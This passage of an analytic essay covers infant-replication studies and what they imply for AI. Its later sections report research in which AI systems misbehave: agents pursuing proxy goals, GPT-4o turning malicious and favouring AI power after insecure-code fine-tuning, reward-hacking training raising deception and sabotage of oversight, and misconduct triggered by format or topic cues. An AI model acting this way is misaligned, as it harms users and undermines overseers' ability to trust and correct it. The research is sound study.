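| ManyBabies 1 | Do infants prefer speech addressed to infants? | 2,329 | Yes, but the effect was about half the size that earlier studies had suggested |
| ManyBabies 2 | Do toddlers use what a person knows to predict what that person will do? | 521 | Unclear, with a difference in the unpredicted direction |
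| ManyBabies 3 | Do infants learn ABA and ABB? | 650 | No difference |
| ManyBabies 4 | Do infants prefer characters who help others? | 567 | No preference |

The ManyBabies Consortium (2020) began by testing a finding that most researchers already trusted, and reported the results in *Quantifying Sources of Variability in Infancy Research Using the Infant-Directed-Speech Preference*. Infants in 67 laboratories heard recordings of North American mothers talking either to their own baby or to an adult, and they looked longer during the speech meant for babies. The effect size was 0.35 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.42), well below the 0.67 of the older meta-analysis. The researchers had expected a smaller effect because they suspected that null results had gone unpublished and that some papers had misreported their effect sizes. If an infant's two looking times correlate at 0.5, a laboratory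 needs about 20 infants for 80% power when the effect is 0.67, and about 66 when it is 0.35.

The preference also appears outside the places where psychologists usually work. In *Exploring Variation in Infants' Preference for Infant-directed Speech*, Tsui, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) tested 200 infants at six sites in Africa. The infants looked about 6% longer for the infant-directed recordings, which was not significantly different from the result for infants elsewhere who took the test in the same way.

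The group average is much more dependable than any one infant's score. Soderstrom, Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the relationship between preferences for infant-directed speech and vocabulary development*, followed up more than 300 of the children at 18 and 24 months and found no link between the strength of their early preference and their vocabulary size. The preference may not help children learn words, or one session may measure an infant's preference too poorly to predict anything, since the scores are not very consistent from one visit to the next.

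ManyBabies 2 grew out of a 2007 study that psychologists often cited as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated that study with 160 toddlers. The team included two of the original researchers and kept the materials as close as it could to the originals, but found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated what the person on screen would do.

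The consortium therefore tested something simpler. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, showed animations of a chase in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. Viewers who keep track of what the chaser knows should look ahead to the hiding place more when the chaser knows about it. The 703 adults did so. The toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked towards the hiding place in both cases, and more strongly when the chaser did not know. Zimmer, who worked on the project and describes it in her dissertation, suspects that the animations may not have isolated the difference between knowing and not knowing, perhaps because the timing differed between the two versions. This is plausible, but the adults' results show that the animations conveyed the difference to at least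 some viewers.

ManyBabies 4, reported by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tried to replicate another study from 2007, in which infants preferred a character that helped another up a hill to one that got in its way. The project tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories. Of those who watched the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. If about half of the 567 infants in the analysis saw each version, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so even a 60% preference for helpers is unlikely in infants tested this way.

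The project excluded 44% of the infants it tested, which is a weakness if those infants would have chosen differently. McMillan and colleagues also mention the pandemic as a possible influence. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2018, had found the preference to be variable but fairly common, according to *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*. As with rule learning, a large coordinated study did not find an effect that appeared in the pooled literature. Kiley Hamlin, who led the 2007 study, helped run the replication and is a co-author.

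### Surprise at impossible events

Many claims about what infants know come from a different design, which no ManyBabies project in the table used. The infant watches an event until it becomes familiar, and then sees two new events, one ordinary and one that should be surprising, such as a ball rolling off a platform and hovering in the air. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, researchers infer that they expected it to fall.

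Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies that compared how long infants looked at expected and unexpected events involving objects and people. The studies included 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25% longer at the unexpected event, an effect size of 0.29. One correction for publication bias reduced this to 0.17, and another reduced it to 0.23. Infants looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies.

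Critics had argued that infants in these studies respond only to how new an event looks. To test this, Kunin and colleagues also measured how much longer infants looked at the ordinary new event than at the last familiar one. This effect of visual novelty (0.24) was about as large as the effect of surprise, but different factors influenced it. The novelty effect was larger when researchers had let infants watch until they lost interest. The surprise effect did not depend on this, and it was smaller in older infants. If surprise were only a reaction to visual change, the same factors should have influenced both effects.

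An effect of 0.29 is not reassuring by itself, because the literature on rule learning averaged 0.25 before the large replications found no effect. The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted to 15 other topics would reduce 0.29 to about 0.05, though that prediction is rough. Kunin and colleagues included five unpublished papers, but four were by Shari Liu, who co-wrote the analysis, so the search found little unpublished work from other laboratories.

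The results of the surprise studies are more consistent than those of the rule-learning studies. About 35% of the variation between their results is due to something other than chance, compared with about 69% for rule learning. This consistency is probably the best reason to trust the average, although a bias shared by all the laboratories would also produce it.

### Which kinds of finding hold up?

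The most secure findings concern what infants attend to without learning anything in the laboratory. Infants look less at something as it becomes familiar, which happened even in ManyBabies 3, and they prefer the speech that adults address to babies. The surprise studies probably reflect a real but modest effect, which could still shrink in a large replication. The weakest claims are that infants learned an abstract rule in a few minutes, or judged a character from a few short scenes, when the evidence comes mainly from small studies.

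Four projects are too few to estimate how much infant research would replicate. The consortium also picked famous findings, which may not be typical, because a striking result from a small sample is more likely both to become famous and to be exaggerated. How much weight a claim that "infants can do X" deserves depends partly on how many infants took part, whether another laboratory found the same thing, and how many inferences it takes to get from the looking times to X.

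### What an AI argument can use an infant finding for

Infant findings can show that a task is learnable. If seven-month-olds learn the ABA rule from 48 sequences, then a learner with little experience can do it, and any theory that rules this out is wrong. The failed replications remove nearly all the support for the claim that infants learn the rule this early and from so few examples. Humans can still learn it at some point, because adults plainly can. Such a demonstration is most valuable when no machine can do the task yet, and it adds very little once one can.

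The failed replications matter less when infant findings are used as a clue to innate structure, because the 1999 study was weak evidence of innateness even when psychologists trusted it. Those failures don't affect the evidence from newborns' brains, and the surprise studies are still some evidence that infants have early expectations about objects and people.

Even a secure finding that infants have innate machinery for abstraction would not show that neural networks cannot abstract, because a network could acquire something similar through training. Arguing from infants to the limits of networks also requires showing that abstraction cannot arise any other way, which infant experiments cannot establish.

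**A benchmark for how much data a learner needs.** If infants do not learn the rule in two minutes, the contrast with the thousands of examples a network required deserves almost no weight. A broader comparison would still hold, because estimates of how much language children hear in total do not depend on the experiment.

Doubts about infant findings matter least when the studies are used as **a source of test designs**. Testing learners on new items, and giving half of them one pattern and half the other, is good practice whether or not infants pass. Yang and colleagues used the ABA and ABB patterns to study Llama, and their conclusions about its attention heads don't depend on the infant results. Other AI tests also have roots in infant research. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) mentions the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of tasks about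 how people and other agents behave, and MEWL, a set of word-learning tasks.

A failed replication removes the infant score that a network would be compared with. If infants do not pass a test they were thought to pass, a network's failure on it does not show that the network is worse than an infant. Researchers can use results from adults or older children instead, as long as they say so.

### A worked update

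How much should a failed replication change someone's view of neural networks? Suppose that the claim in question is "standard neural networks cannot generalize abstractly", and that someone gives it a probability of 0.5 if infants learn rules and 0.3 if they do not. These numbers are made up for illustration. The overall probability is

P(claim) = P(infants learn rules) × 0.5 + P(infants do not) × 0.3

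Before the replications, this person was 90% sure that infants learn rules. Afterwards the figure is 40%.

Before: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

After: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

A collapse in confidence about infants therefore moves the claim about networks by only 10 percentage points. The reason is that the change in one belief carries over to the other only in proportion to the gap between the two conditional probabilities:

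change in P(claim) = change in P(infants learn rules) × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10

Someone who considers infants more relevant to networks will put the two probabilities further apart. With 0.7 and 0.2, the claim's probability falls from 0.65 to 0.40. With 0.5 and 0.45, it falls from 0.495 to 0.47, a negligible drop. A narrow gap seems more reasonable, because what infants can do depends on human brains, and the link to networks depends on a disputed theory about what any learner needs.

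If the possible effect is small, the data roughly support lowering the probability that infants learn rules from 0.9 to 0.4. That fall requires evidence 13.5 times more probable if infants do not learn rules than if they do. The Dutch replication gave a Bayes factor of about 3 against the effect, and ManyBabies 3 gives roughly 4 when the rival hypothesis is a difference of around 5%. If the two are independent tests of the same hypothesis, their Bayes factors multiply to 12, which lowers 0.9 to 0.43. If the 4 is replaced with the Bayes factor of about 30 that Visser and colleagues report, the probability falls to about 0.09. The probability of the claim about networks then falls to 0.32, a loss of only a third.

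This calculation treats looking times as a fair test of whether infants learn rules. Anyone who thinks infants might learn a rule without showing it in their looking times should update less.

### When someone tests the network itself

A direct test of a network can make the infant evidence nearly irrelevant, just as a barometer is little help in judging whether it is raining once somebody has looked out of the window.

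Suppose a network passes a fair test on new items. Assume the probability of passing is 0.8 if the claim that networks cannot generalize abstractly is false, and 0.02 if the claim is true, since a network might still pass through some flaw in the test. The result is then 40 times more probable if the claim is false. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.48 before the test would now give it about 0.023, and someone who started at 0.38 would give it about 0.015. The infant replications made a difference of 10 percentage points before the test and make a difference of less than one after it.

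One success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Testing a claim about what networks usually do would take many observations, and indirect evidence would stay relevant for longer.

Whether a direct test of a model makes infant findings irrelevant also depends on the exact claim. Llama's success with ABA and ABB patterns refutes the claim that no neural network can apply an identity rule to items absent from the examples. It leaves open whether a network could learn the rule from a few minutes of experience after a childlike start. There is still little direct evidence on that question, so good infant data would matter, but it is lacking.

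### Why the failed replications do not vindicate networks

The replications weakened an argument against neural networks, but they did not test any networks. Before considering direct evidence about networks, the person in the worked example still assigns a probability of 0.38 to the claim that standard networks cannot generalize abstractly. The replications also do not affect Marcus's derivation about one-hot networks, because it does not rely on infant findings.

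Supporters of neural networks also have weaker evidence, because the models they built to match the 1999 looking times reproduced a pattern that infants do not generally show.

Visser and colleagues write that their result leaves open whether networks without symbols can explain rule learning, but that the statistical account has the advantage of being simpler. That advantage does not help much here, because a null result leaves no learning for either account to explain.

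### How much language do children hear?

Some facts about development are much better supported than the rule-learning result. The most relevant to AI is that children learn to talk from far less language than models are trained on. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. In homes with little talk, the total by five may be ten times lower, about 6 million. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on 500 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times the high estimate and 80,000 times the low one. Even a 20-year-old who reads a lot has perhaps heard or read 400 million words.

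Training sets have grown since then. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

Researchers extrapolate these estimates from samples of what children hear, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The gap is several thousandfold, so an error of that size would still leave it very large. The estimates also don't rely on looking times. Frank adds that a child at the low end of these estimates can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

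Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age:

odds of saying the word = constant × ageᵏ

The constant depends on the child and the word. If each word a child hears counts equally at every age, k is 1, and a child who is 10% older has 10% higher odds of saying a word. Frank's estimates of k ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the older child's odds are about 2.7 times the younger child's. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

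Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children. The estimates for these models clustered around 1, so the models learned gradually and did not speed up.

Frank acknowledges several limits of the study. The data are parents' reports of the words their children say, and talking gets easier with age, so some of the acceleration may not come from learning. Children's brains mature, while a model's design stays fixed. A large language model also does its fastest learning in context, which this comparison does not measure. Frank answers that in-context learning usually appears only after far more data than any child receives.

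### Replies to the comparison

**Models may not need all the data they get.** Developers train large models on trillions of words so that the models learn about law, chemistry and programming as well as grammar. The size of the training set therefore overstates what a network needs to learn a language. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a model with 160 million parameters scored 74% on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, after about 300 billion tokens. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has encountered, though the paper offers the human comparison only as an illustration.

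Other models have learned much of their grammar from far less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that models trained on fewer than 10 million words score in the same range as models trained on 10 to 100 million. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text.

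Part of the gap remains. According to *A retrospective analysis*, models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, whatever text they learned from. Children process sentences much as adults do by about five, after hearing around 50 million words. This bears on the poverty of the stimulus, an old argument that grammar must be innate because children hear too little evidence to work it out. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested the argument with training sets of 10 to 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech at the smaller sizes, with simple written text standing in for shared reading.

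A model's failure on such a test is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because a different network might succeed on the same text and transcripts leave out most of what a child experiences. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pooled recordings from several children and still had only 4.67 million words, far fewer than a child hears in the early years. It also cautions that GPT-2-type models are not models of how children learn.

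Children hear "cup" while looking at a cup, holding it or asking for it. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) notes that counting tokens may mislead because a model receives only the raw text. Frank (2023) lists two related explanations for why children need fewer words than models: the richness of children's senses and the back-and-forth of conversation. If either is right, children get at least as much information as models do, but in a different form.

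Conversation could also help because adults simplify their speech for children. Frank's 2026 study gives two reasons to doubt that this explains the acceleration. Parents do not generally adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and sorting a model's training text from simple to complex has not improved its performance.

**Evolution did some of the learning.** Human brains start with structure that natural selection shaped, and a network with random weights has nothing comparable. On this view, a fair comparison would count evolution as part of the infant's training. This is the reply that helps Marcus, because the more of the gap between infants and networks evolution explains, the more innate structure there must be. But the gap would look the same if the senses or conversation were responsible, so its size cannot show which explanation is right.

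Frank (2023) points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support, while they give models hard reasoning problems. Giving both the same tasks would be fairer and might shrink the gap in how many words each needs. He doubts it would close the gap, because adults pass most of the tests set for models after encountering far fewer words than models do.

Researchers can separate these explanations by holding the data constant and changing the learner. For example, in the BabyLM challenge, which Frank describes, entrants train models on a fixed set of 10 million or 100 million words. Adding sight, sound and conversation to the data is harder, because there are too few recordings of children's lives to train a large model.

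The data gap supports a narrower conclusion about AI than the 1999 study seemed to. Children learn from far less data than current training methods need, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. The gap gives no reason to think that a network trained on trillions of words will fail to learn something. It should matter most when forecasting how AI will perform on tasks with little training data and how much training methods could improve.

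## What follows for forecasts of how AI systems will generalize goals and values?

Findings on infant rule learning give little support to three conclusions people draw from human learning about the goals and values AI systems will acquire. Some conclude that a principle such as "do no harm" will not carry over to new cases. Others might conclude that systems without abstract rules have no coherent goals to fear. Optimists point out that children acquire values, and infer that AI systems can too. Researchers have begun to test directly how trained networks extend their goals and conduct to new situations.

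### Will "do no harm" carry over to new cases?

Marcus doubts that language models can be aligned, or made to have the goals and conduct their developers intend. At a conference in December 2025, he said that a model may harm humans even when told not to, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He attributed this to a lack of world models.

He gave a fuller argument that year in a short essay, *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* He argued that a system that can't reliably obey simple constraints, such as the rules of chess, can't obey anything like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Language models broke the rules of chess even though they could state them correctly, and they failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. He concluded that perhaps people should pause the use of generative AI in safety-critical work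 until it follows rules much more reliably.

A comparison with infants would do little to strengthen this argument. The comparison assumes that infants have variables and can therefore treat "harm" as an open category that covers cases they have never met, while networks learn only the harms that resemble their training examples. The large replications undermined the claim about infants, and Llama's success with identity rules refutes the general claim about networks. However, "harm" is a much harder category than "same", so a model's success with ABA patterns doesn't show that it has learned "harm".

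The failed replications don't weaken Marcus's argument, because it depends on how well current models follow rules. Models have improved a great deal at this since he wrote, as their ARC-AGI scores show, but reliability is different from generalization. A system that follows a rule 99% of the time has clearly learned something general, but it would still break the rule 10,000 times in a million uses.

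Some replies to the essay questioned the link between rules and safety. One pointed out that humans don't follow rules reliably either, and that organizations cope by having people check each other's work. Another argued that the bigger worry is a system that can follow rules but isn't motivated to follow ours. The second objection is more important, because a model's errors at chess are weak evidence of what it would do if it could play perfectly.

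### Do systems without rules lack goals?

Marcus argues that language models can be dangerous without having goals. He accepts something close to the view that networks only reproduce surface statistics. In *LLMs*, a June 2025 essay, he wrote that language models have no intentions and do not "want" to kill anyone, but they can still issue instructions that would be deadly if someone carried them out.

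The developmental step is again the claim that pursuing a goal in new circumstances requires an abstract representation of the goal, which infants can form and networks can't. That step fails for the same reasons as before, and there is also direct evidence that networks can have fairly coherent preferences in situations they were not trained on.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes using reinforcement learning, in which an agent is rewarded for success and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. An agent might first learn to reach a red cross, then, in a second stage of training, a black ring. The researchers then put two objects in the maze, often ones that had never been the agent's goal, and recorded which it reached first. They ran this test 100 times for each of 276 pairs.

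To measure coherence, they gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of cases, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

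This is a weak sense of "goal". An agent that simply prefers crosses to rings would qualify, and these agents are tiny compared with language models. But nothing in the training required them to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, so the result counts against assuming that a network's behaviour will become random outside its training data.

### Do children show that values can generalize well?

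Optimists point out that people come to care about things beyond their own comfort. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that humans are therefore a neglected source of evidence about how a learning system acquires values. A genome can't list the people someone will love, so those attachments must come from fairly crude rewards combined with a lifetime of learning. If researchers understood how this happens, they might be able to produce something similar in a machine.

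Critics replied that people have empathy because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems do not go through the same selection. Supporters answered that evolution shaped a learning process rather than installing values directly, and that engineers could copy this process without repeating evolution, much as they built aircraft without breeding birds. This is a fair answer, but it helps only if someone works out what the process is.

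Another objection was that people treat each other decently partly because nobody has overwhelming power, and that we are much less kind to animals. Supporters replied that parents have great power over their children and usually love them, and that some people become vegan out of concern for animals. They conceded that someone who had held total power all their life would probably not treat others well.

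Supporters also see the variation between people as a reason for hope. Picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, or ten yes-or-no choices. They argue that if so little selection makes a noticeable difference, there is probably room to go much further. However, a test for kindness may pick the person who is best at seeming kind.

Supporters use developmental evidence to explain how the process works. In one sketch, children first learn abstractions by predicting what will happen around them, and rewards later attach value to concepts the child already has. The sketch took this order of events from the timelines of developmental psychology, though its author admitted being able to fill in only parts of the story. The 1999 study would have been good evidence that abstraction comes early, and the preference for helpers would have been good evidence that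 some social evaluation does too, but neither finding replicated. The surprise studies still give the sketch modest support.

These losses don't defeat the optimists' case, because its main evidence is that ordinary adults care about others. That evidence shows that a human brain with a human upbringing often acquires values that extend to strangers, but it doesn't follow that a network trained on text, and then on human ratings or rewards, will do so. The word counts that make children look like such efficient learners of language are also weak evidence of how much experience a child needs to learn values.

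If evolution is compared to training, humans can also serve as an example of training that produced the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that evolution selects for descendants, but people care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. However, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope won a $50,000 essay prize in 2023 for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new domains while it departs from human values.

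One side compares AI training with a lifetime of learning, and the other with evolution. Either comparison might be better, but testing trained networks is a more direct way to find out what training does.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

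Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal definition applies when the agent's reward is low and its path through a level is better explained by pursuit of some goal than by a mechanical routine with no goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect stand-in for the goal they intended. The CoinRun reward was correctly specified, since only the coin gave any reward.

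A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixed the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

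Langosco and colleagues suggest that this can happen only if the training is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills and contains a proxy, something that correlates with reward during training but not afterward. Both conditions are common outside video games. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends on what its design and training method make easy to learn.

### Which abstraction does a network settle on?

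The CoinRun agent did generalize abstractly. It learned to go to the right-hand end, a relation that applies to any level, including new ones, and it applied that relation well. But its trainers had a different abstraction in mind. Whether a network generalizes abstractly is therefore a separate question from which abstraction it learns.

Training data alone can't answer the second question when two goals fit it equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. Something other than the data must determine which goal the agent learns, and it is hard to guess what. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem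 (89% of 102 trials), so it had generalized by colour. Brown and Young's agents, also in mazes, relied more on shape than on colour. If this preference can differ between two maze experiments, intuition is a poor guide to how a language model will generalize "be honest".

For a forecaster, the probability that a system has learned the intended principle is roughly

P(it generalizes abstractly) × P(it settles on the intended abstraction, if it does)

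Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first claim, that networks generalize abstractly, and 0.5 to the second. The product is 0.45. With these invented numbers, evidence about the second claim would matter more. Raising the first probability to 1 would increase the product only to 0.5, while raising the second to 0.9 would increase it to 0.81.

The infant studies are only weak evidence about the first probability, as the worked update showed, and direct tests of language models have made even that evidence almost irrelevant.

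Infant studies are barely relevant to which description a system will learn when its training fits more than one. The closest result is probably Gerken's, in which nine-month-olds did not generalize the ABA pattern when every sequence had "di" in the middle. As in CoinRun, the training fit more than one description. But the study was small, its literature has not replicated well, and even a solid result about syllables would not let us predict which description of "harm" a language model will learn. That depends on the model's design, its training text and the order of its training.

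### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training could change a language model's behaviour broadly. They further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it gave dangerous medical advice and spoke in favour of humans losing power to AI. A model trained on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

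*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that researchers had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate because those questions were not selected for their answers. Selecting striking examples is also a problem in infant research.

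The finding counts against the idea that networks learn only surface statistics. Bad Python code has almost no words in common with bad medical advice. If the model had only learned to write flawed code, its answers to other questions should not have changed. It seems to have learned something more like "act as a malicious assistant", which is abstract but not what anyone would want it to learn.

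In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) decomposed GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and found ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less.

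This suggests that the model already had the concept of such a character from its earlier training, and that fine-tuning made it more active. Similarly, examples in a prompt strengthened the identity-rule circuit in Gemma but did not create it. Wang and colleagues also got broad misalignment from reinforcement learning in which the only signal was a reward for wrong answers. They take this as a sign that the broad pattern is easy to specify.

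### When does it happen?

Follow-up studies have also found that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but their results differ on how common this is. Wang and colleagues found it after training on bad advice in each of the eight subjects they tried, from health to car maintenance, and in models that had never had safety training. Training on reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in real coding tasks did not produce broad misalignment, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

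Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each from different random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three other models did so once. Across all the models tested, larger ones were more affected (a correlation of 0.67). The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the training was supposed to teach.

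Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They left out test items from the same subject as the training. The score for each kind of misconduct is

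score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and no change gives 0. The averages differed enormously between models:

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
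| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every model in the table has well under 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues used many kinds of training data besides insecure code. After training on insecure code, their models scored zero on average on the eight questions that Betley's team chose, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's result for small models. Bad advice seems to affect small models more readily than bad code does.

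The extreme results in the table are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so its score may partly reflect that it had become worse at answering. The fine-tuning method may have trained only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Each model had only one training run per dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that a second run can produce different results.

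The findings also conflict on how lasting the effect is. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but traced most of this to differences in response length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Researchers also disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Besides the persona account, some have proposed that models respond to the intent implied by the data, or that the effect comes from the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can test these accounts against each other while each rests on different models, data and methods.

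### Misconduct that appears only in context

A model that looks repaired may still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

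| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The questions were not about code, and only the format of the answer had changed. The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. Even after 10,000 of these conversations, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. This result makes the quick repairs in other studies less reassuring.

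In a second experiment, they trained models on recipes that were harmful only if they contained fish. Generic questions then produced no misaligned answers. When 20% of GPT-4o's training recipes were harmful and the question mentioned fishing or the sea, the rate of misaligned answers on three example questions was between 1.4% and 8.7%. The model had learned roughly to "be malicious when the sea comes up", which is broader than giving harmful recipes but narrower than being malicious everywhere. No one would have predicted this from the claim that networks generalize abstractly or from the claim that they don't.

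These results partly support Marcus. A superficial feature, such as a format or a topic, can determine whether a model follows the principles its developers taught it. But the feature triggers a broad pattern of conduct that was not in the training examples, and a system limited to surface statistics should not have such a pattern.

### Which experiments would help a forecaster more?

The useful experiments train a model on data that fit several principles and test it where those principles call for different behavior. In the earlier example of a company that trains a system never to mislead customers in e-mails, the training fits "don't deceive anyone", "don't deceive customers" and "don't write anything a reviewer would object to". To tell these apart, researchers could test whether the system misleads a supplier, or whether it makes a false statement that no reviewer could catch. They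 could then change how many situations the training covers. In CoinRun, varying two per cent of the levels made a large difference, and forecasters would like to know the equivalent figure for honesty in a language model.

Most research on emergent misalignment is about how bad conduct spreads. It would be at least as useful to know whether good conduct spreads as easily, for example whether training a model to admit its mistakes in mathematics makes it more honest about medicine. Wang and colleagues found that training on harmless examples unrelated to the original misconduct could realign a misaligned model. That is encouraging, but restoring a character the model already had may be easier than teaching it a new principle.

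The tests also need many models, several training runs for each and questions chosen in advance. Infant researchers learned this with some difficulty, and the gap between 20% and 6% shows it applies to AI research too. Some of the questions should imitate the style and subject of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard tests.

Forecasters would gain most from methods that predict how a model will generalize before anyone trains it. Brown and Young built one for their maze agents. They describe an agent by a few numbers, representing things like how much it values each colour and shape, and simulate how the rewards in each stage of training would change them. They then use the numbers to predict the agent's choices between new objects, even for kinds of training the method was not fitted to. Brown and Young found that values from the first stage often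 persisted through the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. If that holds for language models, a forecaster would need to know a system's whole training history, because the last stage alone would be misleading.

Early signs suggest that something similar may be possible for language models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. A good test would be to publish such predictions for a model and dataset that nobody has yet combined, then run the training.
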